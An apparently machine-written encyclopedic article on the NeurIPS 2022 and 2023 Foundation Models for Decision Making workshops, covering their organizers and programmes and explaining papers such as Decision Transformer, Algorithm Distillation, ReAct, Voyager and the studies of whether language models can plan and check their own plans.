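# The Foundation Models for Decision Making workshops at NeurIPS 2022 and 2023

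## What the workshops were and who took part

Foundation Models for Decision Making (FMDM) was a one-day workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest yearly conferences on machine learning. It took place twice, on 3 December 2022 and 15 December 2023. The organizers wanted to bring together researchers who build large pretrained models, such as GPT-3, and researchers who study how machines can learn to choose actions, for instance in games or robotics. The two groups had seldom worked with each other.

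A NeurIPS workshop is a side event with its own organizers, call for papers and reviewers. Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* that the conference had accepted 63 of 106 proposals that year, 48 of them to meet in person. FMDM was one of the 48. They also noted the many strong proposals from reinforcement learning, so FMDM's organizers faced a lot of competition.

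### The two fields and their vocabulary

A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad data, such as text and images from the web, and then adapted to many tasks. Sequential decision making means choosing a series of actions, each of which affects the situation the agent faces next, as when a program plays chess or a robot clears a table.

*Foundation Models for Decision Making* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2023), a survey that shares its title with the workshop, gives the standard formulation of such problems. At each step *t* an agent observes a state *s*ₜ and picks an action *a*ₜ. The environment returns a reward *r*ₜ, a single number, and moves to a new state. The agent picks its actions according to a policy, written π(*a*|*s*). In current work the policy is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible action. A trajectory is the recorded sequence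 of observations, actions and rewards from one attempt. Its return is the sum *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the policy by trial and error to maximise the expected return. Trials can be slow, and with a car or a patient they can be dangerous. Offline RL avoids new trials by learning from a fixed record of past behaviour. However, the policy may drift towards actions that the record barely covers, where the data cannot correct a wrong estimate of their value. Yang and colleagues explain that offline methods often add a penalty that keeps the policy, or its value estimates, close to the data.

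An older method, behavioural cloning, doesn't use rewards. It trains the policy to make an expert's demonstrated actions likely, by minimizing the average of −log π(*a*|*s*). Language models train on the same kind of loss, with the next word (or piece of a word) in place of the action. A good part of the 2022 programme started from this similarity. If a trajectory is a sequence like a sentence, then the networks that predict sentences might also produce good behaviour.

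The remaining terms come from work on language models. A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly acts through tools or in an environment and reads the results. A reward model is a model trained to predict how highly people would rate an output, and developers use its predictions as the reward in further training. Overoptimization is training too hard against those predictions, which can raise the score while the true quality falls because the predictions are imperfect.

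Yang and colleagues attribute the separation between decision-making researchers and the builders of foundation models to different applications and interests, and the working habits they describe differed just as much. Decision-making researchers mostly took one task at a time and trained a network on it from scratch. This was enough to beat people at board games and Atari video games, but it was inefficient. Learning a single Atari game could take seven days of play on a graphics processor, and the resulting skills generalized poorly. The web is full of articles and videos about how to play Atari games, but an agent that learns from scratch doesn't use them. The builders of foundation models had billions of images and words, but this static data contains no rewards and no actions to imitate, and a model trained on it does not learn from the consequences of what it does.

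### The first edition, New Orleans, December 2022

Seven researchers organized the first workshop: Sherry Yang, Yilun Du, Jack Parker-Holder, Siddharth Karamcheti, Igor Mordatch, Shixiang Shane Gu and Ofir Nachum. They announced eight invited speakers, who represented both research communities.

Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford and Deepak Pathak of Carnegie Mellon came from planning and robotics. Thomas Wolf led the science team at Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library of open models, and Machel Reid worked on language processing at the University of Tokyo. Dale Schuurmans of Google Brain and the University of Alberta had worked in many areas of machine learning. Gabriel Barth-Maron of DeepMind had helped build Gato, a single network that plays games, captions images and controls a robot arm. Jim Fan of NVIDIA worked on agents in video games.

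The titles ranged from Kaelbling's *What does an intelligent robot need to know?*, a long-standing question in robotics, to Fan's *Open-Ended Embodied Agents with Internet-Scale Knowledge*.

In the abstract that NeurIPS published, the organizers called foundation models for decision making "largely underexplored, underutilized, and lacking solid empirical and theoretical grounding", and listed four difficulties. One aim of the day was to discuss how, "if at all", such models can help decision making.

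The first difficulty was that many of the usual tests were close to Markovian, meaning that the current state already contains everything an agent needs to know. A model whose strength is reading long sequences has little to gain on such tests, so the organizers suspected that its value would show only on harder tasks. Another difficulty was that states, actions and rewards are different types of data and vary from task to task, whereas text has the same form in every task. It was also unclear how a pretrained model should keep learning from new experience once it could act. Finally, theory already lagged behind practice in decision making, and the organizers feared that hasty use of large models would widen the gap.

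Two other NeurIPS workshops took up the subject the day before FMDM met. One was on language and reinforcement learning (2022), and its description mentioned recent work that used large language models as planners. The other was the *3rd Offline RL Workshop* (2022). FMDM brought these existing lines of work together under the name of foundation models.

### The second edition, December 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three days before the first workshop and long after its deadline for papers. The first topic in NeurIPS's *Call for Submissions* (2022) was the application of foundation models to control, planning, RL and imitation learning. In NeurIPS's *Call for Submissions* (2023), the first topic was agents "interacting with humans, computers, tools, simulators, physical world, and each other". The next was rethinking how decision-making agents are built in the light of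 "ChatGPT and language model plug-ins". The 2023 call still included control and RL, under "traditional decision making problems".

The 2023 abstract also dropped the doubt expressed by "if at all" in the earlier one, and described how foundation models and decision making "can benefit each other". The remaining questions were about method, such as how to find algorithms as practical as reinforcement learning from human feedback for other decision problems, or how to get around the lack of actions in pretraining data. Other items, including the requests for benchmarks, theory and generalist policies, barely changed. Neither call listed safety as a topic.

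Yang, Nachum, Du and Mordatch organized both editions. In 2023, Stephen McAleer, Linxi (Jim) Fan, Jeannette Bohg and Schuurmans replaced the other three 2022 organizers. Fan and Schuurmans had spoken at the 2022 workshop. Karamcheti stayed on as a reviewer.

According to the NeurIPS website, the 2023 *Foundation Models for Decision Making* workshop was held in Hall E2 in New Orleans and opened with posters at 8:15 a.m. local time (listed as 6:15 a.m. Pacific). Percy Liang (Stanford), Ruslan Salakhutdinov (Carnegie Mellon) and Jürgen Schmidhuber (KAUST, in Saudi Arabia) spoke in the morning. Phillip Isola (MIT), Xinyun Chen (Google DeepMind), Chelsea Finn (Stanford), Russ Tedrake (MIT and the Toyota Research Institute) and Kristen Grauman (University of Texas at Austin and Meta's research laboratory FAIR) spoke after lunch. The schedule also included a short session of industry demonstrations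 and a panel, which was listed as overlapping with Grauman's talk by 15 minutes.

Five of these eight speakers also had papers on the programme. Liang, for example, co-authored a benchmark for AI research agents that had its own talk slot. Organizers presented work too, including Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, which Fan co-authored, and a paper on overoptimization, which McAleer co-authored. The reviewers included Shuyan Zhou, first author of WebArena, and Guanzhi Wang, first author of Voyager. Such overlap is common at workshops, where the people best placed to review are often those who submit. But it means the programme records what one fairly connected group of laboratories was doing in those two years, and is a less reliable guide to the field as a whole.

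### How papers got in, and where they went next

Both workshops used double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Papers could be four to nine pages long in 2022 and four to ten in 2023. The organizers welcomed early demonstrations of an idea in both years, and in 2023 they also invited live demos, code and blog posts.

The workshop was non-archival, meaning it did not formally publish its papers and authors could still publish them at a conference later. Authors could also submit work that was under review elsewhere, but not work that another venue had already published or accepted. Both calls for papers named ICLR 2023, another large machine learning conference, as an example of a venue where a paper might be under review. In the second call, the example was evidently left over from the first, since ICLR 2023 had ended months earlier.

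These rules matter for any judgement of the workshop's influence. An author could finish a paper for ICLR, send the same text to FMDM, and present it in December while waiting for the decision. The talks suggest that many did just that. Eight papers had fifteen-minute talks in 2022 and six had ten-minute talks in 2023. (On the 2023 page NeurIPS labels every paper both "Poster" and "Oral", but only these six have a place in the timetable.)

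| Year | Contributed talk | Subject | Later published at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making? | Generating trajectories with a diffusion model | ICLR 2023 |
| 2022 | Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training | Robot rewards learned from human videos | ICLR 2023 |
| 2022 | VIMA: General Robot Manipulation with Multimodal Prompts | A robot arm instructed with text and images | ICML 2023 |
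| 2022 | Robotic Navigation with Large Pre-Trained Models of Language, Vision, and Action | A robot that follows written directions | CoRL 2022 |
| 2022 | ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models | Language models that alternate reasoning and action | ICLR 2023 |
| 2022 | Generative Pretraining for Black-Box Optimization | Improving designs from past evaluations | ICML 2023 |
| 2022 | In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation | A transformer that imitates a learning process | ICLR 2023 |
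| 2022 | Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers | Language models that write prompts | ICLR 2023 |
| 2023 | Universal Visual Decomposer | Splitting long robot tasks into subgoals | ICRA 2024 |
| 2023 | Goal Masked Diffusion Policies for Unified Navigation and Exploration | One policy for robot navigation and exploration | ICRA 2024 |
| 2023 | Motif: Intrinsic Motivation from Artificial Intelligence Feedback | Rewards from a language model's preferences | ICLR 2024 |
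| 2023 | WebArena: A Realistic Web Environment for Building Autonomous Agents | A test of agents on working websites | ICLR 2024 |
| 2023 | Free from Bellman Completeness | Offline RL that joins pieces of trajectories | ICLR 2024 |
| 2023 | Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents | A test of agents that run experiments | ICML 2024 |

All fourteen papers later appeared at a main conference, eight of them at the next ICLR. ICML is the third large machine learning conference, alongside NeurIPS and ICLR, while CoRL and ICRA are robotics conferences. The robot-navigation paper appeared soonest, at CoRL 2022, which opened less than two weeks after the workshop. FMDM gave these papers an early audience, but it probably did not prompt the work, since their authors had already written up most of them for another venue.

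### From offline RL to language-model agents?

The two calls for papers suggest that the workshops' subject changed between 2022 and 2023. The accepted papers offer a way to check this, although the 2022 list takes some piecing together.

NeurIPS's page for the 2022 *Foundation Models for Decision Making* workshop lists 47 sets of authors without titles. It omits some entries, including Shah, Osinski and Ichter (2022), *Robotic Navigation with Large Pre-Trained Models of Language, Vision, and Action*, although a recording of that talk exists, and Nguyen (2022), *ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning for Reliable Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The organizers' own list has 42 titles and omits different papers, including Memisevic (2022), *Decision Making as Language Generation*. Matching authors to titles across the two lists and counting each paper once gives 54 papers. The 2023 page lists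 100 papers when those with two labels are counted once.

The organizers did not sort the papers by subject, so the categories below are unofficial. They are based mainly on the papers' titles, and each paper is counted once.

| Main subject | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models that plan, act, use tools or converse towards a goal | 9 (17%) | 37 (37%) |
| Offline RL, sequence models of behaviour and other RL methods | 26 (48%) | 29 (29%) |
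| Robotics and embodied vision | 10 (19%) | 15 (15%) |
| Rewards and human preferences | 2 (4%) | 7 (7%) |
| Other | 7 (13%) | 12 (12%) |

Some papers could reasonably be classified differently. Papers on robots that take their plans from a language model are under robotics here, and moving them to language-model agents and planners would raise that category's share in both years. The main shift is too large to depend on these cases. The share of papers on language-model agents and planners more than doubled, and RL methods fell from almost half of the programme to under a third.

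The workshop nearly doubled in size from 2022 to 2023, and 28 of the 46 additional papers were about language models that plan or act. The number of papers on RL methods also rose slightly, and there were more papers on robotics.

The wording of the titles changed even faster than the subjects. Nine titles contained "offline" in 2022, but only four did in 2023, when there were almost twice as many papers. The number of titles containing "agent" or "agents" rose from three to seventeen, and none of the three in 2022 referred to a language model that acts. ReAct, the 2022 paper whose method most resembles what people now call an agent, does not have the word in its title.

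The topics of the talks changed less than those of the posters. One of the eight talks in 2022 was about a language-model agent, compared with two of the six in 2023. Two talks in 2023 were about robots, and one talk each year was about offline RL. Because the organizers chose the talks, the surge among the posters seems to reflect a change in what people submitted more than the organizers' influence, even if their new call for submissions invited it.

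### After 2023

It is unclear whether the organizers attempted a third edition, but other workshops took up the subject within months. Reinforcement Learning for Real Life had met at NeurIPS 2022 on the same day as the first FMDM. Its website lists an event on the synergy of reinforcement learning and large language models at the February 2024 meeting of AAAI, a general artificial intelligence conference. In May 2024, ICLR hosted two more workshops, one called Generative Models for Decision Making and the other devoted entirely to language-model agents.

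## How the papers turned pretrained models into agents

The survey by Yang and colleagues appeared in March 2023, three months after the first workshop, and three of its six authors organized both workshops. It groups research by the role a foundation model plays in a decision-making system. The model can generate behaviour, predict how the world will respond to that behaviour, or turn images and text into representations that a separate policy uses. A language model can also be the agent itself, acting through conversation or tools.

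Much of the work on generating behaviour borrowed only the network design and training loss of language models. Researchers trained these networks from scratch on records of games or simulated robots. ReAct and Voyager instead used language models already trained on large amounts of web text, and relied mostly on prompts. These two papers influenced today's language-model agents more than the work that trained networks from scratch.

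### Behaviour as a sequence to predict

The Decision Transformer (2021) is the best-known attempt to treat behaviour like text. The workshop organizer Igor Mordatch was one of its authors. The method starts from recorded trajectories and computes the return-to-go for every step *t*. This is the sum of the rewards from that step to the last step *H*, without the discount γ:

*g*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*_H

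A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, then learns to predict each action from the earlier states and actions, the current state and the return-to-go. Training minimizes the average of

−log π(*a*ₜ | *s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *g*ₜ)

This is behavioural cloning with one extra input. During training, *g*ₜ is the reward the recorded agent went on to collect. When the trained model acts, the user sets *g* to the return they want. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received and passes the remainder to the model. If the data contain both good and bad play, asking for a high return should lead the model to imitate the good play.

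The method is simple and may not need a transformer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a small ordinary network given the current state and desired return matches the Decision Transformer on most tasks in a standard set of simulated locomotion tests, so most of the performance seems to come from including the desired return as an input.

Some researchers tried to use pretrained language models for decision making. At the 2022 workshop, Memisevic discussed the difficulties of fine-tuning a language model on decision-making data and tested solutions on a shortest-path problem. If this fine-tuning worked, decision making could become one of the model's many tasks, and skills might transfer between them. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that pretrained language models are a useful starting point for offline RL even when the data contain no text, which they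 find surprising.

### Why asking for a high return can fail

Suppose that reward comes only at the end of a trajectory and that the data contain three recordings.

| Recorded trajectory | Reward at the end |
|---|---|
| A → B → D | 0 |
| C → B → G | 1 |
| A → E | 0.5 |

The best plan from A is to go to B and then to G, for a reward of 1. Both steps are in the data, but no recording follows the whole plan. At A, the training data include a move to B with a return-to-go of 0 and a move to E with a return-to-go of 0.5, but no move with a return-to-go of 1. When 1 is requested, the model may well pick E, because 0.5 is the closest match.

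A value-based method works backwards instead. The best recorded action at B leads to a reward of 1, so B has the value 1. Moving from A to B is therefore worth 1 and moving to E is worth 0.5, so the method picks B. Researchers call this stitching, because it joins the start of one trajectory to the end of another.

In *Return Augmentation gives Supervised RL Temporal Compositionality*, a poster at the 2022 workshop, Paster, Pitis and colleagues changed the training data with an algorithm called SuperB, which looks for trajectories that cross and combines their rewards into new returns. In the example, two recordings cross at B, so the step from A to B could get a return-to-go of 1, and the request at A would then have a match. They report that SuperB beat earlier return-conditioned agents by orders of magnitude in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze. But SuperB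 uses dynamic programming, the same kind of backward calculation as value-based methods, so it loses some of the original simplicity.

*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), presented as a talk at the 2023 workshop, gave the weakness a firmer theoretical basis. It proved that return-conditioned policies can fail even when the environment is deterministic and the data cover every action in every state. One proof shows that when a policy sees only the current state and the desired return, two problems with different rewards can produce identical training data, so the policy must fail on at least one of them. A second proof covers decision transformers with a memory of any length, assuming that they mix recorded behaviours when given an unfamiliar target return. If two mediocre trajectories start in the same state and earn the same return, the model has no basis for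 choosing between their first actions when asked for a higher return.

Zhou and colleagues also found a point in favour of return conditioning. Q-learning, a common value-based method, repeatedly replaces its estimate of an action's value with the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best next action:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *r*(*s*, *a*) + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

The value network must be able to represent the result of every Bellman update, a condition called Bellman completeness. Making the network larger does not guarantee this. Zhou and colleagues constructed problems in which the value network has to grow in proportion to the number of states, while a return-conditioned policy of fixed size is enough. Return conditioning can therefore be the easier method if the data already contain excellent trajectories.

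Their own algorithm tries to combine both advantages. It learns to predict how the environment responds, generates imaginary trajectories, and keeps those whose predicted return is higher than any in the data. It then trains a return-conditioned policy on them. In one maze test, half the recordings reached the goal by a detour and half stopped partway along the shorter route. The best recorded return was 71.8. The new method averaged 91.5 and the Decision Transformer 57.2. CQL, a value-based method that can stitch in principle, averaged 34.8, so the advantage in the A–B example does not always appear in practice.

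On three simulated robot tasks that required joining two recorded phases, the new method succeeded 48%, 51% and 68% of the time, and the Decision Transformer never succeeded. These results come from only four training runs per method, and plain imitation already reached 61% on the last task. Zhou and colleagues left random environments as an open problem.

Asking a model for a high return fails in a different way when outcomes are random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that such a request favours actions that sometimes turn out very well over actions with a high average return. Suppose one action always returns 0.9, and another returns 1 once in a hundred times and otherwise 0. Every recorded return of 1 followed the second action, so a model asked for a return of 1 will choose that action, even though its average return is only 0.01.

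Language-model agents in 2026 still produce their actions as sequences, but the user generally gives them a goal in words instead of a desired return. Reinforcement learning has replaced the return request by training the model directly towards a high average reward.

### Algorithm Distillation

A Decision Transformer does not improve through its own trial and error without further training. Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind suspected that the training data were the reason, because earlier models had learned from agents that were already experts, or from excerpts of learning histories too short to show any improvement. For *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), they used whole learning histories instead.

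"In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation" first ran an ordinary RL algorithm on many separate tasks and recorded all its attempts, or episodes, from the poor early ones to the competent late ones. It then trained a transformer to predict each action from a history spanning several episodes. The loss is the sum of −log *P*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), where *h* is the record of past observations, actions and rewards and *o* is the new observation. Because the recorded agent keeps improving, the transformer can predict its next actions well only if it learns how the agent improves. On a new task, the transformer's weights stay fixed, but its actions improve as its context fills with its own attempts.

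An agent could not solve the test tasks without exploring. In Dark Room, the agent moves on a 9-by-9 grid, sees only its own coordinates and has 20 steps to find an invisible goal. In Dark Key-to-Door, it must find an invisible key and then a door, also invisible. The possible positions of the key and door give 6,561 tasks, of which fewer than 2,000 appeared in training. Watermaze is a three-dimensional maze that the agent sees as images.

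Algorithm Distillation improved within its context on all the tasks. A comparison model trained only on expert trajectories did not in most settings, which supports the suspicion about the data. Laskin and colleagues also compared Algorithm Distillation with RL², a method that interacts with the environment during training, and treated RL²'s score as a rough upper limit. Algorithm Distillation matched that score in the Dark tasks and came within 13% of it in Watermaze.

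The transformer even learned new tasks from less experience than the algorithm it had imitated, though the algorithm eventually reached slightly higher scores. It needed less experience partly because the algorithm ran many copies in parallel and pooled what they learned. The transformer was trained on the record of a single copy, which improved quickly for its own amount of experience because it also learned from the others.

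Near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes, which was feasible because episodes in these tasks lasted at most 50 steps. Laskin and colleagues said the main limitation was that most problems of interest have much longer episodes.

Contexts are far longer now, and language-model agents routinely read their own failed attempts and try again. This resembles Algorithm Distillation, but developers generally train the behavior more directly, by applying RL to the language model itself instead of recording another algorithm's progress and training the model to imitate it.

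### Pretrained models in robots

The robotics papers used pretrained models mainly to understand instructions and images. *VIMA* controlled a robot arm through prompts that mix words and pictures. Yang and colleagues list its data as 650,000 successful trajectories from 17 simulated tasks. The navigation system of Shah, Osinski and Ichter combined existing models. A language model extracted landmarks from written directions, a vision-language model recognized them in camera images, and a navigation model drove the robot to them.

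### ReAct

By 2022, researchers knew that language models answer many questions better if they first write out their reasoning, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. However, a model that only reasons cannot check its facts, and one that only acts tends to lose track of its goal. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between reasoning and acting.

Formally, ReAct added language to the set of actions. An ordinary action goes to the environment and brings back an observation. A language action, called a thought, only adds text to the context, which the model reads before its next step.

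The table below shows a shortened version of one of the examples that Yao and colleagues wrote by hand and put in the prompt. The question is how high the land is in the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. The model can search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer.

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the area, then its elevation | search[Colorado orogeny] | An episode of mountain building in Colorado |
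| Nothing here about the eastern sector | lookup[eastern sector] | It extends into the High Plains |
| Find the elevation of the High Plains | search[High Plains] | The name refers to two regions |
| Choose the American one | search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 ft |
| This answers the question | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | |

The model, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, received one to six examples per task, and its weights did not change. In tasks with many actions, thoughts appeared wherever the model generated them rather than at fixed steps.

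Yao and colleagues used four test sets. HotpotQA has questions that require several Wikipedia pages, and FEVER has claims to verify. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores. WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to buy an item that fits a description. The figures are percentages of correct answers or completed tasks.

| Test set | Actions only | ReAct | System trained for the task |
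|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.7 | 27.4 | 67.5 |
| FEVER | 58.9 | 60.9 | 89.5 |
| ALFWorld | 45 | 71 | 37 |
| WebShop | 30.1 | 40.0 | 29.1 |

ReAct's written thoughts helped only a little with answering questions and checking claims, and specially trained systems remained far ahead on both tasks. On HotpotQA, chain-of-thought prompting without actions scored 29.4%, slightly better than ReAct. Combining the two methods raised the score to 35.1%.

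The gains on the interactive tasks were much larger, but the ALFWorld comparison somewhat overstates ReAct's advantage. The 71% came from the best of six prompts, and the average was 57%. Yao and colleagues also excluded a fine-tuned GPT-2 model because it was trained on all the task types together, though it had done much better than the trained system in the table. In WebShop, human experts still did better, succeeding 59.6% of the time.

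The team read 200 HotpotQA attempts, half by ReAct and half by chain-of-thought prompting, to see how the methods failed. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Faulty reasoning, which included repeating the same thoughts and actions in a loop, caused 47% of ReAct's failures and was its most common problem. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, and most of the rest were reasonable answers that did not match the official wording.

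It is less clear why ReAct works. *ReAct* reports that adding thoughts to actions improved performance in all six controlled trials in ALFWorld. But *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task. Even replacing words with synonyms could hurt performance. This is a serious objection to the claim that the thoughts themselves improve planning, but it matters less for agents that no longer depend on handwritten examples.

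*ReAct* had already tested fine-tuning. Smaller versions of PaLM handled the method badly when they were only prompted. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful ReAct trajectories, the 8-billion-parameter version beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter version. Yao and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning as a further step.

Yang and colleagues made a similar proposal a few months later. They pointed out that no existing work let a model improve its use of tools through repeated feedback from them. They suggested search engines, databases and compilers as training environments. One suitable method is policy gradient, in which the model attempts tasks many times and training raises the probability of the actions in the more successful attempts.

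Developers have since widely adopted this kind of training, which has largely replaced handwritten traces for teaching a model when to reason and when to use a tool. The loop of thought, action and observation is still in use. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on industrial 3D printing, describes it with tool calls as the actions.

### Voyager

ReAct starts every task with the same examples and keeps nothing from the previous task. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager, an agent that accumulates skills as it plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft increasingly advanced tools. Voyager prompts GPT-4, without changing GPT-4's weights, to write short programs that control the character.

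The system has an automatic curriculum. GPT-4 receives the character's inventory, surroundings and health, and lists of completed and failed tasks, then proposes a next task that is new but not too hard. In a desert, for example, it might suggest collecting sand and cactus before looking for iron.

GPT-4 then writes a program for the task, and three kinds of feedback help it correct mistakes. The game reports what is missing, such as two more planks for making sticks. The code interpreter reports errors, such as an attempt to craft an acacia axe, which does not exist in Minecraft. GPT-4, prompted separately, judges whether the task is complete and suggests improvements if it is not. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

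The system stores successful programs in a skill library, each with a numerical representation of its description. For a new task, it uses these representations to find the five most relevant programs and adds them to the prompt, so that GPT-4 can build complex skills out of simpler ones.

In Minecraft, Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the alternatives. It made its first wooden tools after 6 rounds on average, while AutoGPT, a popular agent program of the time, needed 92 and ReAct never made any. Wang and colleagues had to adapt the other systems to Minecraft, since none was designed for the game. Voyager was the only system to make a diamond tool, though in only one of three runs.

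The team then tested which parts of the system mattered by removing or replacing them. Using a random curriculum cut the number of items the agent found by 93%, and removing the check for task completion cut it by 73%. The agent found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did.

Voyager reached wooden and stone tools about as fast without its skill library as with it, but without the library its progress levelled off later. In a new world with an empty inventory, the full system succeeded in every attempt at four unfamiliar tasks, taking about 18 to 21 rounds for each. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts but usually took longer.

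Voyager received text about its surroundings instead of images and controlled the character through ready-made commands, so it avoided the problems of vision and fine movement that occupy much of robotics. GPT-4 sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as crafting a copper sword, or tried to use cobblestone as fuel.

Coding agents in 2026 still write programs, run them and use the error messages to correct them, and many save instructions or scripts for later tasks. Voyager improved only through its library and prompts, while GPT-4 itself stayed the same. Models now learn much of the skill of writing and correcting code through reinforcement learning before they start a task, so agents have less need for fixed retry rules and elaborate prompts.

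## How the papers tested planning and agents

ReAct and Voyager worked in settings where the agent could see an action fail and try again, so their successes don't show whether a language model can plan a whole course of action before it starts. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University addressed this question at both workshops and mostly found that models could not. Other papers there reported large gains when a planner received feedback. These two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, and newer models have since beaten most of the scores.

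### What counts as a plan

Researchers in automated planning use a strict definition. A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action *a* has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. The action is possible if all its preconditions are in *s*, and it leads to the new state

*s*′ = (*s* without the facts that *a* deletes) + the facts that *a* adds

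A plan is valid if each action is possible when it is taken and the final state meets every part of the goal. A short program can check this, so no person has to judge the plan.

The standard example is Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks on a table. A hand can hold one block at a time, and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose a yellow block sits on a red one, with a blue one beside them, and the goal is a tower with red on blue and blue on yellow.

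| Step | Valid plan | Invalid plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift yellow off red | Lift yellow off red |
| 2 | Put yellow on the table | Put yellow on the table |
| 3 | Pick up blue | Pick up red |
| 4 | Stack blue on yellow | Stack red on blue |
| 5 | Pick up red | Pick up blue (impossible, because red is on top of it) |
| 6 | Stack red on blue | |

The invalid plan achieves half of the goal by step 4, but doing so blocks the other half. Avoiding the mistake requires thinking ahead about what each action will change.

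### The 2022 test

At the first workshop, *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) argued that the usual reasoning tests for language models were too shallow to support the claims people based on them. The paper introduced a program that generates Blocksworld problems, translates them into English and checks the answers. Each prompt contained the rules, a solved example and a new problem.

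They tested GPT-3, InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions), and the open model BLOOM. They gave both GPT-3 models 500 problems per task and BLOOM 100 or 200.

| Task | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a valid plan | 0.6% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Find the cheapest plan | 0.2% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Make a new plan after an unexpected change | 5.6% | 4.8% | 3% |
| Reuse the first part of the example's plan | 0% | 14.4% | 0% |
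| Solve the example again with its goals in a different order | 77.4% | 76.8% | 21% |

A model could solve the last task by copying the plan in the prompt, which is probably why the scores were so much higher. But GPT-3's score fell to 22% when the example stated only part of the final arrangement and the new problem stated all of it, even though the same plan still worked.

Of 50 people who each tried one of the problems, 39 (78%) found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were the shortest possible. The comparison somewhat favours the people, who practised on an example first and could draft a plan before entering it, while the models had to write the plan immediately, without intermediate reasoning. But these advantages can hardly explain a gap between 78% and 5%.

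The paper's title is stronger than its conclusion. Valmeekam and colleagues offered the problems as a test for future models and did not rule out that a language model could someday reason about actions. But they expected little improvement from fine-tuning.

### Can a model check its own answers?

By 2023, many researchers hoped that language models could improve their answers by critiquing their own work, since for many problems checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Kambhampati's group doubted that this difference would help a language model. They argued that if a model mostly retrieves text resembling what it has seen, the difficulty of the underlying computation should not affect its performance.

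Two sets of experiments with GPT-4 tested the idea, and the group presented work on both subjects at the 2023 workshop. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) used 100 Blocksworld problems. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) used 100 graph-colouring problems. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines, and the task is to colour the points so that no two joined points share a colour. Checking a colouring only requires going through the lines one by one.

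Both studies compared three set-ups. In the first, GPT-4 answered once. In the second, GPT-4 checked its answer using a separate prompt, then received any criticism and tried again, for up to about 15 rounds. The third kept this loop but replaced GPT-4's check with a sound checker, an ordinary program that never accepts a wrong answer.

| Set-up | Blocksworld | Graph colouring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers once | 40% | 16% |
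| GPT-4 checks its own answers | 55% | 1% |
| A sound program checks GPT-4's answers | 88% | About 40% |

GPT-4 was too lenient in checking Blocksworld plans. It approved 38 of the 45 invalid final plans, so the loop often stopped too early. In graph colouring it was too strict. It produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the graphs, but when prompted to check its work, it never recognized one. It usually reported a conflict between two points that no line joined, then replaced the correct colouring with a wrong one. The only success was a correct colouring produced in the last round, too late for GPT-4 to reject it.

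In a separate test, GPT-4 accepted only 2 of 100 correct colourings. It was therefore no better at checking colourings than at finding them, at least with these prompts.

Stechly and colleagues also found that telling GPT-4 only to "try again" worked about as well as giving it the sound checker's full list of errors. They then dropped the feedback, asked GPT-4 for 15 separate answers and used the checker to pick out any correct one. This also solved 40% of the problems. The improvement came from having more guesses and a reliable way to recognize a correct one.

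If each guess had an independent 16% chance of being right on every graph, at least one of 15 guesses would be right about 93% of the time (1 − 0.84¹⁵). The actual figure was 40%, which suggests that GPT-4 had almost no chance of guessing right on many of the graphs, so extra guesses helped little there.

The Blocksworld evidence on feedback is less clear. The sound checker raised the score to 74% when it reported only that a plan was wrong, and to 86% when it also identified the first error. Valmeekam and colleagues considered the difference minor. Each test had 50 problems, so the difference was six problems. It could still be a real benefit that the tests were too small to establish.

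### Why other papers found that feedback helped

At the 2022 workshop, Shreyas Sundara Raman and colleagues presented corrective re-prompting, a method for repairing plans for household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator. An action fails if its preconditions don't hold, for example if the character tries to pick something up with both hands full. The method then prompts the language model with a description of the error to get a corrective step. They later extended the work as *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022).

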